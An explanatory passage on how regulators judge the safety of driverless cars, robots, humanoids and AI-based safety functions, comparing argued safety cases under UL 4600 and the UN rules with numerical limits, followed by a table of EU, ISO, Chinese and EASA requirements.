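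Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, argues that being safer than human drivers on average isn't enough. A car could meet a target for limiting deaths and still drive negligently in some situations, or shift risk from its passengers to pedestrians or road crews. UL 4600 therefore requires an argument, supported by evidence, that covers each hazard. The UN rules similarly require a safety case and set no crash rate.

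Argued judgement also has a serious weakness, because it depends on the people who read the argument, as the Nimrod safety case showed. An authority with few specialists may find it hard to reject a long argument from a company that knows its system far better. A rejection based on a failed numerical test is much easier to defend in court.

Numerical limits would be most useful for events that happen often enough to count. For example, an authority could limit the share of closed lanes that a car enters. If the cars entered none of 299 closed lanes drawn from the conditions where they operate, that record would support a limit of 1%. The company couldn't offset a bad result with safe miles elsewhere. For deaths and other events too rare to count before release, the authority has to rely on an argument for why the available evidence is enough.

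| Field | What the maker has to show | To whom | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery with conventional safety functions | The machine meets the essential health and safety requirements | Usually itself, with a file that authorities can inspect | Risk assessment, with failure rates supplied by standards | Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU machinery with a self-evolving safety function | The learned safety system meets the same requirements | A notified body | The same, with AI requirements to follow | Outside assessment from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
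| Industrial robots under ISO 10218 and R15.06 | Each safety function reaches its required level | Customers, inspectors or assessors | Dangerous failures per hour for hardware, a controlled process for software | 2025 editions published |
| AI in safety functions under TR 5469 and TS 22440 | TR 5469 sets no requirements | Nobody | Classes of technology and levels of use | TR 5469 published in 2024; TS 22440 unfinished |
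| Humanoids in the EU | The machine meets the general machinery requirements | Usually the maker itself | No agreed test for falls | No specific ISO standard published by September 2026 |
| Humanoids in China | To be set by future standards | To be decided | Grades of capability and test methods proposed | Draft plan, comments closed 23 September 2026 |
| Driverless cars under the UN rules | A safety case, an audited management system, credible tests and monitoring | An approval authority, or the maker itself where the law allows self-certification | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
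| Aircraft in the EU | Learning assurance, in addition to normal certification | EASA | About one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the aircraft; assurance levels for software | Guidance from 2024; consultation on formal specifications opened November 2025 |
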